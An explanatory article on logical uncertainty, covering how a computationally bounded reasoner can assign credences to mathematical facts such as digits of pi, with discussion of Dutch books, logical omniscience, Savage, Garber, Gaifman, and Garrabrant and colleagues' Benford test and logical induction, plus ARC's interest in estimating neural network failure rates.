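# Subjective probability for mathematical facts: the credences of a computationally bounded reasoner and their use in AI alignment

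## What does it mean to give a probability to a digit of pi?

A credence, or subjective probability, is a reasoner's degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most everyday credences concern events in the world, such as tomorrow's weather, but a reasoner can also have them about mathematics. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on making AI systems safe, gives an example of each. An observer might assign 52 percent to the blues winning the next election and 50 percent to the trillionth digit of pi being even. This observer thinks the blues are slightly more likely to win than to lose, and has no reason to lean towards either even or odd for the digit.

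The second number is harder to make sense of. Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and its digits could not have been different. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the example of a much later digit, the one at position 10^100 (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Most people would give each of its ten possible values a probability of about one in ten, even though nothing about the digit is random and any claim about it is already true or false. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI alignment researchers publish and debate, describes it as uncertainty about computations.

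### Two ways to be unsure what a machine will do

A simple example shows the difference between doubt about the world and doubt about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows its program, the complete list of instructions by which it turns an input into an output. Suppose first that a coin toss determined the input and the observer did not see the coin. The observer is then unsure of the output, and thinking will not help, because someone has to look at the coin. How it landed is an empirical fact, one that depends on how the world happens to be.

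Now suppose that the observer knows the input, and that the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Nobody has run it yet, so the observer is again unsure of the output. This time, though, the observer could work out the answer inside the closed room, given enough time, pencil and paper, without any new observations. The output is a logical fact, which means that mathematics alone determines it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that thinking can and should change the observer's belief here, and that the standard axioms of probability don't allow for such a change.

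In the second case, the observer in effect lacks a proof. A proof is a finite chain of steps that starts from accepted axioms and reaches the statement in question, with each step following from earlier ones by a stated rule. A correct run of a program counts as a simple kind of proof, since every step follows from the instructions. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Someone with an opinion about a conjecture is in much the same position as the observer in front of the idle machine. The practical difference is that a known amount of work is certain to settle the digit of pi, while for many conjectures nobody can name an amount that is sure to be enough.

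People still change their opinions about conjectures. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result about the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture. It is reasonable to ask how much they should have raised it, and that question makes little sense unless their credence was already a number.

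### Credence as a price

Philosophers and statisticians have long used bets to express confidence as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces a classic version to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In this version, a person's credence in a statement is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

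Suppose a bet pays one dollar if a statement is true. Let *p* be the person's credence in the statement and *c* the price of the bet in dollars. A buyer gains 1 − *c* if the statement is true and loses *c* if it is false, so the buyer's expected gain is *p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*. Buying looks attractive when the price is below *p*, and selling looks attractive when it is above. Neither side has an advantage only when *c* = *p*. ARC's observer would therefore trade the bet on the blues at 52 cents and the bet on an even digit at 50 cents. The observer should buy the second bet at 40 cents and sell it at 60 cents.

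Real people fit this scheme imperfectly. Some refuse to bet at all, and others have different buying and selling prices. A dollar is worth more to a poor bettor than to a rich one, and a bettor may name a false price to exploit someone else's mistake. A prize can also be useless to the person who wins it. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world, and he would have had no use for the million pounds he stood to win. The usual fix is to treat a person's credence as the price they regard as fair, whether or not they actually bet, and to measure the prize by its value to them.

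The philosopher Frank Ramsey noticed in the 1920s that placing a bet may alter the opinion it was supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large bet on sleeping well tonight, which could keep anyone awake. The problem is worse when the bet is about mathematics. A person who could win a fortune by betting on the parity of a digit of pi has a strong reason to compute the digit first, and will then name a price of 0 or 1. A betting price for a logical fact is therefore undefined until we specify how much computing the bettor may do beforehand.

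### The bounded gambler

ARC's definition includes such a limit. Informally, the subjective probability of a fact, whether empirical or logical, is the best guess of "a smart but still computationally bounded gambler". This imaginary gambler has a fixed amount of computing time, and the subjective probabilities are the prices it would name at the end of that time.

The word "smart" keeps the definition from accepting every number that someone feels is right. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they would distrust the methods of a reasoner who was almost sure, without grounds, that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 9. A skilled gambler's price has to reflect whatever evidence the gambler can obtain within the budget. Evidence about the parity of a distant digit is plentiful. MathWorld's *Pi Digits* reproduces a count of the digits among the first trillion decimals, and 500,000,922,020 of them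 are even. That is 922,020 more than half, which is unremarkable because the number of heads in a trillion fair coin tosses would typically differ from half by about 500,000. A gambler who knew only this count might move the price from 0.5 to 0.5000009.

None of this proves that the digits stay balanced. Mathematicians call a number normal if every string of digits turns up in the long run as often as every other string of the same length, and MathWorld lists the normality of pi as unknown. The probability of 0.5 therefore rests on a long search that has found no pattern to justify a different value.

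The probability also depends heavily on the reasoner's computing budget, as ARC's own example, the trillionth digit of pi, shows. People computed that digit years ago. Yee (2021), in *Pi*, a page of records set with the program y-cruncher, lists blocks of digits that end at round positions, and the block for one trillion decimals ends in 02. The trillionth digit is therefore 2 if the count starts after the decimal point and 0 if it starts with the 3, so it is even either way. Wilson (2000), in *10^n-th decimal digit of Pi*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, also gives 2. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports a more recent record of 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days to compute.

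So a person who looks the digit up should pay almost 1 for a bet on "even". A gambler with a minute to think and no table to consult should pay 0.5. Neither of them is making a mistake, and there is no further question about what the probability really is apart from any reasoner and any budget. (The price after looking it up is only *almost* 1 because printed tables and computers can be wrong. That leftover doubt is empirical, and record-setters spend machine time on reducing it. The 2021 record on Yee's page took 108 days to compute and another 34.4 hours to verify.)

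A gambler can do much more than a minute's thought and still learn nothing useful about the digit until the computation is finished. Shigeru Kondo's run to one trillion digits, in May 2010, took 12 days and 9 hours on a two-processor machine. With the methods in use, a gambler who had to stop after a day would have a great many earlier digits but still no reason to move from 0.5. In Kondo's runs two months earlier, doubling the number of digits from 250 billion to 500 billion slightly more than doubled the time, from 83 hours and 35 minutes to 172 hours and 24 minutes. At anything like that rate, no computer on Earth could reach the 10^100th digit, and Yuan's one chance in ten is the best probability anyone can give.

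Days on a particular machine are an awkward unit for a general theory, because machines improve. Computer scientists prefer to describe how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length *n* of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million steps, which a modern computer can run easily, while 2^*n* is more than 10^30 steps, which is far too many to run. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "feasible", and Garrabrant and colleagues use it to limit the bettors in their theory.

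The digits of pi show why it is natural to measure computing time against the length of the input. The position one trillion takes only thirteen characters to write. Each further zero adds one character to the question and multiplies the work by about ten, so with known methods the time grows exponentially with the length of the question. A very short question can therefore require far more computation than is feasible.

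### Who needs such numbers

Mathematicians rely on credences when they choose what to work on. Attempting a proof can take years, and they have to guess beforehand whether the statement is true, because looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample require different work. Occasionally they bet on these guesses. Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Settles Decades-Old Bet About Connected Networks* (2025) describes a friendly debate between Noga Alon and Peter Sarnak at a conference in Lausanne in the late 1980s. They were discussing expanders, which are networks that have few links but are highly interconnected. Sarnak proposed that the best expanders are rare, and Alon disagreed. According to mathematical legend, they bet on it, and decades later a proof showed that both were wrong.

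Software that makes encryption keys needs very large primes, which it finds by drawing large numbers and testing them one at a time. Once the software has drawn a number N, nothing about N is random. But Yuan notes that, before any test of divisibility, a reasonable credence that N is prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a number around 10^300, that is roughly 1 in 691, which a programmer can use to estimate how long the search is likely to take.

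Unlike the credence about the parity of a digit of pi, the credence that N is prime changes gradually with more computation. The last digit shows whether N is odd, and if it is, the credence doubles to about 1 in 345. If N is not divisible by 3 or 5 either, the credence rises to about 1 in 184. A full primality test runs in polynomial time and settles the question in seconds, after which the gambler's price should be 0 or 1. The price for the same fact therefore changes as the computing budget grows, and each value is the best available at its stage.

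AI systems provide an example with more at stake. A trained neural network is also a program, made up of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Given the weights and an exact description of the inputs, the share of inputs on which the network would do something catastrophic is a logical fact, as settled as any digit of pi. But nobody can run the network on every possible input to find that share, and testing a random sample works badly for rare events. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs will miss the problem about 999 times in 1,000. ARC hopes to estimate such failure rates from the weights, before testing has turned up even one failure.

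Once a network is in public use, doubt about its failure rate is partly empirical. ARC concedes that no analysis of a model could determine how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to measthat. But the network's weights already determine what it would do with each request, so someone who knows the weights and is still unsure what it would do lacks only computing time.

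## Why does standard probability theory leave no room for doubt about mathematics?

Assigning a probability of 0.5 to a distant digit being even breaks the ordinary rules of probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of these rules for statements, no probability is below 0, and every logical truth has probability 1. When two statements are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. None of the rules refers to proofs, time or effort.

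A statement B and its negation are incompatible, and "B or not B" is a logical truth, so P(B) + P(not B) = 1. If A logically implies B, then A and "not B" are also incompatible, so P(A or not B) = P(A) + P(not B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). No probability can be above 1, so P(A) can't be larger than P(B), even if no one has noticed that A implies B.

In standard probability theory, if the axioms of arithmetic, which most people accept without reservation, have probability 1, then so does every theorem that follows from them. One such theorem is that the trillionth digit of pi is even, so its probability was 1 even before anyone computed the digit, and assigning it 0.5 would have been a mistake. The theory therefore assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

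The assumption covers small sums as well as deep theorems. If someone is certain that 400 + 1 = 401 and that adding 1 to both sides of a true equation gives another true equation, then after 586 such steps they must be certain that 400 + 587 = 987. A tired person might start to have doubts along the way, but under the axioms certainty cannot drop at any step.

Textbooks usually present probability as a measure on a space of possible states of the world. A mathematical truth holds in every state, so this approach also gives it probability 1. For example, the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2 in every state, so there is "no elbow room" for any probability other than 1 that it is a 2 (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*).

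### A guaranteed loss

Defenders of the probability axioms argue that anyone who breaks them is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the bettor finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a bettor's prices allow no Dutch book exactly when they agree with some probability function.

Suppose a bettor receives two programs that each print one digit. Let A be the statement that the first program prints an even digit, and B that the second one does. Both programs compute the same digit of pi by different methods, so A implies B, but the bettor does not know this. The bettor sees no connection between A and B, gives each a credence of 0.5, and so gives "A and B" a credence of 0.25. At those credences, it seems fair to the bettor to sell a bet on "not A" for 0.50 and a bet on "A and B" for 0.25, each paying 1 if it wins.

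| Case | Bettor's credence | "Not A" pays | "A and B" pays | Bettor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A true, B true | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| A true, B false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |

The deal is even by the bettor's own probabilities, because a 25 percent chance of gaining 0.75 balances a 75 percent chance of losing 0.25. But A implies B, so the case in the bottom row can't happen. A customer who knows this pays 0.75 for the two bets and always collects 1, so the bettor loses 0.25.

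### Inside information

The seller might reply that the customer simply knew more. Suppose there are two closed boxes, and the customer watched someone put prizes either in both or in neither. Let A mean "there is a prize in the left box" and B "there is a prize in the right box". The same two bets at the same prices again give the customer a guaranteed 0.25, yet nobody would call the seller irrational for not having seen what the customer saw.

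The standard answer is that the boxes are not a true Dutch book, because a prize in the left box alone was logically possible and would have made the seller money. With the two programs, there was no logically possible outcome in which the seller made money, so the loss followed from the prices and logic alone.

This is correct by definition, but it is a weaker criticism of the bettor than it seems. In both stories the bettor allowed for a case that the customer could rule out, by looking at the boxes in one and by doing a calculation in the other. Either can cost more than the 0.25 at stake. A bettor who would need twelve days of machine time to discover the link between the programs has a fair excuse for missing it.

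The excuse does not cover every mistake, though. Suppose someone sells a bet on A for 0.40 and a bet on "not A" for 0.40. One of the two must pay 1, so the seller takes in 0.80 and pays out 1. The customer has no real inside information, since a moment's thought would have shown the seller the problem. It seems reasonable to ask a bounded gambler to avoid only the Dutch books it could have found within its computing budget. Garrabrant and colleagues build their theory of logical induction on a weakened rule of this general type. A sensible gambler would also wonder whether two bets are connected if a customer seemed unusually keen to buy that particular pair.

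### The bet worth half a billion dollars

Another argument against intermediate credences uses the principle of explosion, the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the bettor gives credence 0.5 to each parity of some very distant digit of pi. Let Q be the statement that the digit has the parity it does not in fact have. Mathematics refutes Q, so Q implies every statement, including "the bettor wins a billion dollars". Since the bettor gives Q a credence of 0.5, the argument reaches the absurd conclusion that a bet on the digit should be worth at least half a billion dollars.

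The argument goes wrong when the bettor uses the implication. To prove that Q leads to a billion dollars, the bettor assumes Q, computes the digit, finds that Q is false, and applies explosion to the contradiction. Computing the digit takes the most work. The bettor has no reason to believe that Q implies anything about money until that work is done, and by then the bettor knows that Q is false and gives it a credence of 0. The billion dollars therefore never gets a weight of 0.5 in the bettor's reasoning.

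The argument does work against someone who wants to keep both a credence of 0.5 in Q and the standard axioms. Since Q implies the prize, the axioms put the probability of the prize at 0.5 or more. A coin hidden in a box doesn't raise this problem, because logic alone does not refute "heads" even when the coin shows tails. So anyone who wants a credence of 0.5 in a claim about a digit has to give up the rule that credences respect all implications, including undiscovered ones.

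Conditional prices remain a difficulty. A bettor can judge what else would be likely if a coin had landed heads by considering the possible worlds in which it did. But no consistent world has a different value of pi, so a price conditional on Q can't be defined by counting the worlds in which Q is true.

### Savage's question and the attempts to answer it

Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, described this problem in a 1967 paper on the theory's difficulties, quoted by Seidenfeld and colleagues. To comply fully with the theory, a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

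The problem also affects bets on ordinary events. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a statistician who knows π only as far as 3.14159. Someone picks a point at random inside a circle, and the statistician has to price a bet that it lies in a square whose corners touch the circle. With radius *r*, the circle has area π*r*² and the square has area 2*r*², so the statistician's probability for the event is 2/π. But the statistician can calculate its value only as far as 0.6366, and so can't tell whether the bet is cheap, fair or expensive at a price of 0.63662.

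The philosopher Ian Hacking offered a solution in the same year as Savage's paper. Hacking held that what is possible depends on the person. A case stays open until that person knows it is false, and people often fail to put together two things they know. A bettor is then at fault only for losing in every case they still consider open. Until the bettor discovers the link between the two programs, the bottom row of the table is open, so the prices of 0.50 and 0.25 are acceptable.

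It is less clear how credences should change after the discovery. The bettor began with four equally likely combinations of A and B. Suppose the bettor learns only that A implies B, rules out "A true, B false" and scales up the rest. The credence in "not A" then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the bettor then learns that the programs print the same digit, "A false, B true" is also ruled out and the credence returns to 1/2. The credence therefore shifts partway through a discovery that leaves it unchanged overall. More basically, Seidenfeld and colleagues worry about how much of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices remains once each bettor decides what is possible. A bettor who had never noticed that A and "not A" cover every case could sell bets on both for 0.40 each and still count as coherent.

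The British statistician I. J. Good accepted that probabilities change through thought alone and called them evolving, or dynamic, probabilities. In chess, for example, the result of a position under perfect play is a logical fact, but a player's opinion of it changes with every line the player analyses. Good's account describes this change well but does not specify how far an hour of analysis should move the opinion.

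Good also invented an imaginary assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who sees all the evidence and passes on only part of it. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the Stooge to get around Savage's problem. The Stooge picks 10^16 random points in the circle and reports that about 0.63661977 of them fall in a certain region, without revealing that the region is the inscribed square. The statistician, who started with no opinion about the region's size, becomes more than 99.9 percent sure that its true share of the circle lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the true share is 2/π and infers that the statistician should be at least 99.9 percent sure that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2.

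The method gives a sensible credence in a logical fact without breaking any axiom, but only because the statistician doesn't know that the region is the inscribed square. For anyone who does know, the axioms allow only one answer to have a probability above 0. Seidenfeld and colleagues also point out that there is no general way to find a substitute quantity like this one.

Daniel Garber came to the question from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. The standard formula can't account for this support. It gives the probability of a theory H given evidence E as P(H and E)/P(E). If E is already known and has probability 1, this equals P(H), so E gives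 H no support.

In 1915, Einstein learned that the theory implied the known motion. Garber's 1983 paper, *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, proposed letting a reasoner be unsure of such an implication. Garber added "H implies E" to the reasoner's language as a basic statement, L, whose probability can be below 1. The main constraint is that anyone certain of both H and L must be certain of E. Discovering L can then raise the probability of H, but only if the reasoner thought L more likely if H were true than if it were false. Garber's constraint does not guarantee this.

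Garber's reasoner must still recognise every truth that depends only on the words "and", "or", "not" and "if". This is demanding, because checking a formula with a hundred basic statements directly means going through 2^100 combinations of true and false. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no theory of Garber's type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. Even if he is right about Mercury, the bettor still needs a way to price a bet on the unknown digit.

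In 2004, the logician Haim Gaifman went further than Garber by restricting which deductions a reasoner's credences must respect. Two logically equivalent statements can then have different probabilities if the reasoner lacks the resources to connect them. Seidenfeld and colleagues think both proposals are still too strict, because the gaps in a real person's reasoning need not match the limits of any neatly defined system. They add that none of these proposals, including Hacking's, comes with a theory of decision-making, which is a serious omission because the study of probability began with bets.

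### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the axioms but treat some violations as worse than others. Rounding a set of probabilities to two or ten decimal places can produce prices that don't add to 1, but someone who rounds to ten places risks much less. They therefore measure how bad a violation is by dividing the guaranteed loss by the amount at stake.

The seller of the two bets in the table loses 0.25 for sure. The most the seller could lose is 0.50 on the bet on "not A" and 0.75 on the other bet. Dividing the sure loss by the sum of these maximum losses, which is one of the allowed methods, gives a rate of 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent. For the person who sold A and "not A" at 0.40 each, the same calculation gives 0.20/1.20, or about 17 percent. This second mistake is obvious, while the first might take days of computing to find, but the second gets a slightly better score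 because the rate measures how much a mistake can lose, not how hard it was to avoid.

A related measure, scaled by the size of the stake, gives a similar result for a single digit. It defines the incoherence of a price for a mathematical constant as the price's distance from the true value. If the trillionth digit is even, a price of 0.5 on its being even scores 0.5, while a price of 0.9 chosen on a whim gets a better score of 0.1. One question isn't enough to tell skill from luck, which is a reason to judge a bettor's methods over many questions.

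The more useful result is about how to set a new price when the existing ones are incoherent. Suppose a question has three possible answers and a bettor prices each at 0.3, for a total of 0.9 instead of 1. The bettor is then asked to price the third answer against the first, with the bet called off if the second is correct. The ordinary formula, which a coherent bettor would use, divides the third price by the sum of the first and third, giving 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any price from about 0.43 to 0.57 keeps the rate of loss from rising, so the ordinary formula is still safe for a bettor whose prices are already incoherent.

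They also show that such a bettor can recover, this time without anyone hiding the square. If the bettor starts with incoherent opinions about 2/π and updates on the random points by the usual formula, the opinions almost surely converge to the true value and the incoherence shrinks to 0.

### Ideal and bounded standards

Some philosophers doubt that the theory needs repair, since it may describe an ideal that people fall short of. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, by Lopez-Wild, describes a recent exchange on this, in which Jennifer Carr (2022) defends the study of perfectly rational believers with unlimited computing power. She objects that theories of limited reasoners treat some weaknesses, such as a small memory, as excusable and others, such as a habit of relying on bad rules of thumb, as faults. She thinks this distinction is only a matter of convention.

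David Thorstad (2024) replies that there is a principled line, since only lasting features of how a person's mind is built should lower the standard. Working memory capacity is one such feature, but what the person happens to have in mind at the moment is not. Thorstad accepts that what is rational then varies with a reasoner's abilities and with the time and effort needed to use them.

Lopez-Wild objects to both positions. If the ideal theory is the only standard, every human is irrational, and there is no interesting difference between a careful planner and someone who reads tea leaves. Under the bounded theory, the answer to any general question about rational belief depends on the reasoner. This dependence seems harmless for prices of mathematical bets, since a price isn't arbitrary once the bettor's computing budget is known.

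Lopez-Wild proposes keeping the standard theory and adding one limit, that a computer program must be able to work out the reasoner's credences, given as much time and memory as it needs. A norm that no program could follow does not bind any real reasoner. This limit can also lead to stronger rules. Philosophers disagree about whether the addition rule should extend to infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities, and Lopez-Wild proves that computable credences always obey the extended rule.

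A program with unlimited time can compute any digit of pi, so a reasoner limited only by computability has no reason to price Savage's bet on a digit at 0.5. The computability limit matters for statements that no known computation is sure to settle, such as the twin prime conjecture.

### No program can satisfy the axioms

No program, however long it runs, can assign probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic in a way that satisfies the standard axioms. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of learning from evidence. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, and ideally computable.

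In 1982, Gaifman and Marc Snir constructed a theory for such languages in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, so no algorithm can compute them. If a formula could define them, then "x has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula does that.

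Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker requirement. Only sentences provable from Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, must have probability 1, and the addition rule applies only to provably incompatible sentences. Probabilities that satisfy this requirement exist, and for any sentence, a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. But the user can never tell how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They consider such probabilities useless for finite beings.

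No program can compute probabilities of this kind to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, it could also go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. At each one, it would accept either the sentence or its negation, choosing an option that keeps the probability of everything accepted so far above 0. At least one option always does, and the program would eventually identify one. This would produce a computable and consistent list of sentences that includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic and settles every arithmetical question. Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem rules out any such list.

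This weakens the case for holding real reasoners to logical omniscience. Carr can still say that it describes an ideal, since her ideal believers have no computational limits. But if nobody is obliged to do the impossible, no person or machine is at fault for falling short of it, even with more time or faster hardware.

Dropping all logical constraints would remove the problem, but a reasoner who sees no connections between statements has little use for a logical language. Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening the constraints rather than dropping them. One possibility is to require only that a reasoner become certain of B after learning both A and that A implies B. Under that rule, the bettor with the two programs could offer the original prices, but would have to withdraw them on discovering that the programs compute the same digit.

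## What makes one guess better than another when the answer is already fixed?

Rules about how probabilities relate to each other don't fully determine their values. A bettor who assigns 0.9 to "even" and 0.1 to "odd" for every distant digit of pi obeys the addition rule, yet 0.5 for each seems a better guess. Since each digit is already either even or odd, it isn't obvious what "better" means here.

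Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines two friends who see the number 7614829 on a passing car's plate. One bets that the number is composite (that it has smaller factors) and offers odds of 10 to 1. Neither can test this in their head. The other friend checks that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, applies the usual formula for the density of primes, and estimates in their head a 22 percent chance that it is prime. Taking the bet breaks even at a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, so the friend accepts. The friend loses, because 7614829 is 271 times 28,099.

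Accepting the bet was sensible, but its result alone cannot show that. A common way to grade a probability *q* is the squared error, (*q* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. The estimate of 22 percent scores about 0.05, while someone who said "certainly composite" without thinking would have scored a perfect 0. For any single question, the guess with the best score is always 0 or 1, whichever is right.

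A limit on computing time does not solve this by itself. Consider two programs, one that prints 1 and one that prints 0. Both finish almost instantly, and for the statement that the trillionth digit of pi is even, the program that prints 1 gives the correct answer. For every yes-or-no question in mathematics, one of these two programs is correct, even if nobody knows which. Defining a bounded gambler's "best guess" therefore requires some condition besides the time limit.

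### Scoring a method over many questions

The standard approach is to score a method over a long family of questions and compare it with every other method that runs within the same computational limits. The family has to be long because a program can store a few answers in advance but has no room for all the answers to a long enough list.

Suppose that half of the late digits of pi are even. A method that always assigns probability *q* to a digit being even then has an average score of ½(1 − *q*)² + ½*q*² = ¼ + (*q* − ½)². Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, always answering 0.9 scores 0.41, and always answering 1 scores 0.5. Tossing a coin for each digit and giving the result with certainty also scores 0.5 on average.

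A rival can get below 0.25 only by giving different answers at different positions. Suppose some quick calculation picked out one position in ten, and 60 percent of the digits at those positions were even. Answering 0.6 there and 0.5 everywhere else would score 0.249. A program that computed every digit would score 0, but no known program can compute the late digits within the budget. Calling 0.5 the best guess therefore means that no program within the budget can find even a slight pattern in the parities.

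Squared error suits this purpose because it does not reward exaggeration. If a share *p* of the statements is true and a method always outputs *q*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For claims that a late digit is a 7, always answering 0.1 scores 0.09 on average, and always answering 0 scores 0.1.

### Fifty percent as a claim about pseudorandomness

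A sequence is pseudorandom if a fixed rule produces it but no reasoner with a given amount of computation can tell it from a random one. The more computation is allowed, the stricter the standard. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main definitions. Under the strictest, Martin-Löf randomness, a sequence must pass every test that a program could carry out, however long it takes. The digits of pi fail because a program can compute them. Cryptographers only consider tests that run in polynomial time. They study generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long output, and in 1982 Andrew Yao showed that such an output passes all these tests exactly when no polynomial-time program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

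Pi has no secret seed, so only the computation needed to reach a position can make its digits hard to predict. With known methods, the time required grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write the position. For late digits, it therefore seems that no polynomial-time method can do better than assigning a probability of 0.5.

As of March 2026, nobody had proved that pi is normal, meaning that all digit strings of the same length appear equally often in the long run (Thimons, 2026, *Tidy Tuesday*). For all anyone knows, the digit 5 could stop appearing after the quadrillionth place, according to Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* The evidence against such surprises comes from checking the digits computed so far. John von Neumann proposed the first computation of pi on the ENIAC computer, which reached 2,037 decimal places in 1949,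 partly to study how the digits are distributed. Numerous statistical checks since then have found nothing unusual, according to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2012) in *Normality and the Digits of π*. In *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (2012), the same group tested about four trillion digits of pi in base 16, and these too looked normal.

Even a proof that pi is normal would not justify a credence of 0.5. Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112..., is formed by writing the whole numbers in order, and it has been proven normal in base 10. Always answering 0.5 for the parity of its digits scores 0.25, but a fast program can calculate the digit at any position and score 0. A credence of 0.5 for pi therefore assumes that pi has no such shortcut. Statistical tests on known digits can rule out only the patterns that someone thought to look for, and proving the assumption would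 require showing that every possible fast program fails. Kosoy expects provably best guesses to be difficult to construct because they need such a proof of hardness.

### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) turned the same idea into a test for programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. The test uses a rapidly growing sequence of numbers, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

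The *n*th sentence in the Benford test states that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1. All these numbers are powers of 3, and powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is *d* with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). This is because 3^*k* begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of *k* × log₁₀3 is below log₁₀2, or about 0.301, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as *k* increases. For a reasoner that cannot compute the digit, the only reasonable credence in each late sentence seems to be about 0.301. A program passes the test if its probability for the *n*th sentence approaches log₁₀2 as *n* grows. The program may run for a very long time on each sentence, but its time limit must follow a fixed formula, and the numbers eventually outgrow any such formula.

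The test assumes that this selection of powers of 3 also follows Benford's law and contains no pattern that a program could exploit in time. Garrabrant and colleagues think the law probably holds here, and note that any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys it would also work.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that earlier proposals did not guarantee a sensible answer to such a question. These proposals centred on coherent distributions, which obey the addition rule and give probability 1 to every theorem, including the output of every computation that finishes. No program can calculate such a distribution, so in 2012 Abram Demski proposed programs that keep revising their probabilities and approach one in the limit.

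But a guarantee about the limit does not constrain any particular stage. A program could assign 0.999 to the claim that 3↑³3 begins with a 1, keep that value for as long as the universe lasts, and still be coherent in the limit. It would have to correct the value only once it had found a proof. Requiring certainty about every theorem with a proof below some length does not help either, because the program could still assign any probability to claims with longer proofs.

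*Inductive Coherence* proposes a stronger condition, that a program must learn relations between sentences before it can prove them. Suppose a fast procedure lists pairs of claims, and the two claims in each pair are provably equivalent. The program's probabilities for the two claims must then get closer together as it moves down the list, even if the shortest proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially. This would help a bettor who faced many pairs of programs without knowing that both programs in each pair compute the same digit of pi, though it would not determine what price to give bets on both. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, the condition does not lead a program to assign 10 percent probability to the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7.

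The Benford test has the opposite weakness. A programmer can pass it by writing the number 0.301 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It applies to any set of sentences that behaves like a series of tosses of a biased coin, which they call an irreducible pattern. A program must be able to recognise the members of the set within the time limit, and mathematics must settle each member one way or the other. Now let a selection program of *K* bits pick out some of the members, and let *r* be the share of true sentences among the first *m* that it picks. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability *p* if, for some constant *c* and every selection program,

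|*r* − *p*| < *cK*√(log log *m*)/√*m*.

The right-hand side shrinks as *m* grows, at about the rate at which the frequency of heads in real coin flips approaches the coin's bias. The bound is looser for longer selection programs because they could have some of the answers written into them. The preprint of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proves that if a coin with bias *p* decided every sentence, the result would almost surely be an irreducible pattern. To pass the general test, a program must assign probabilities that approach *p* on every such pattern, without being given the pattern or *p*.

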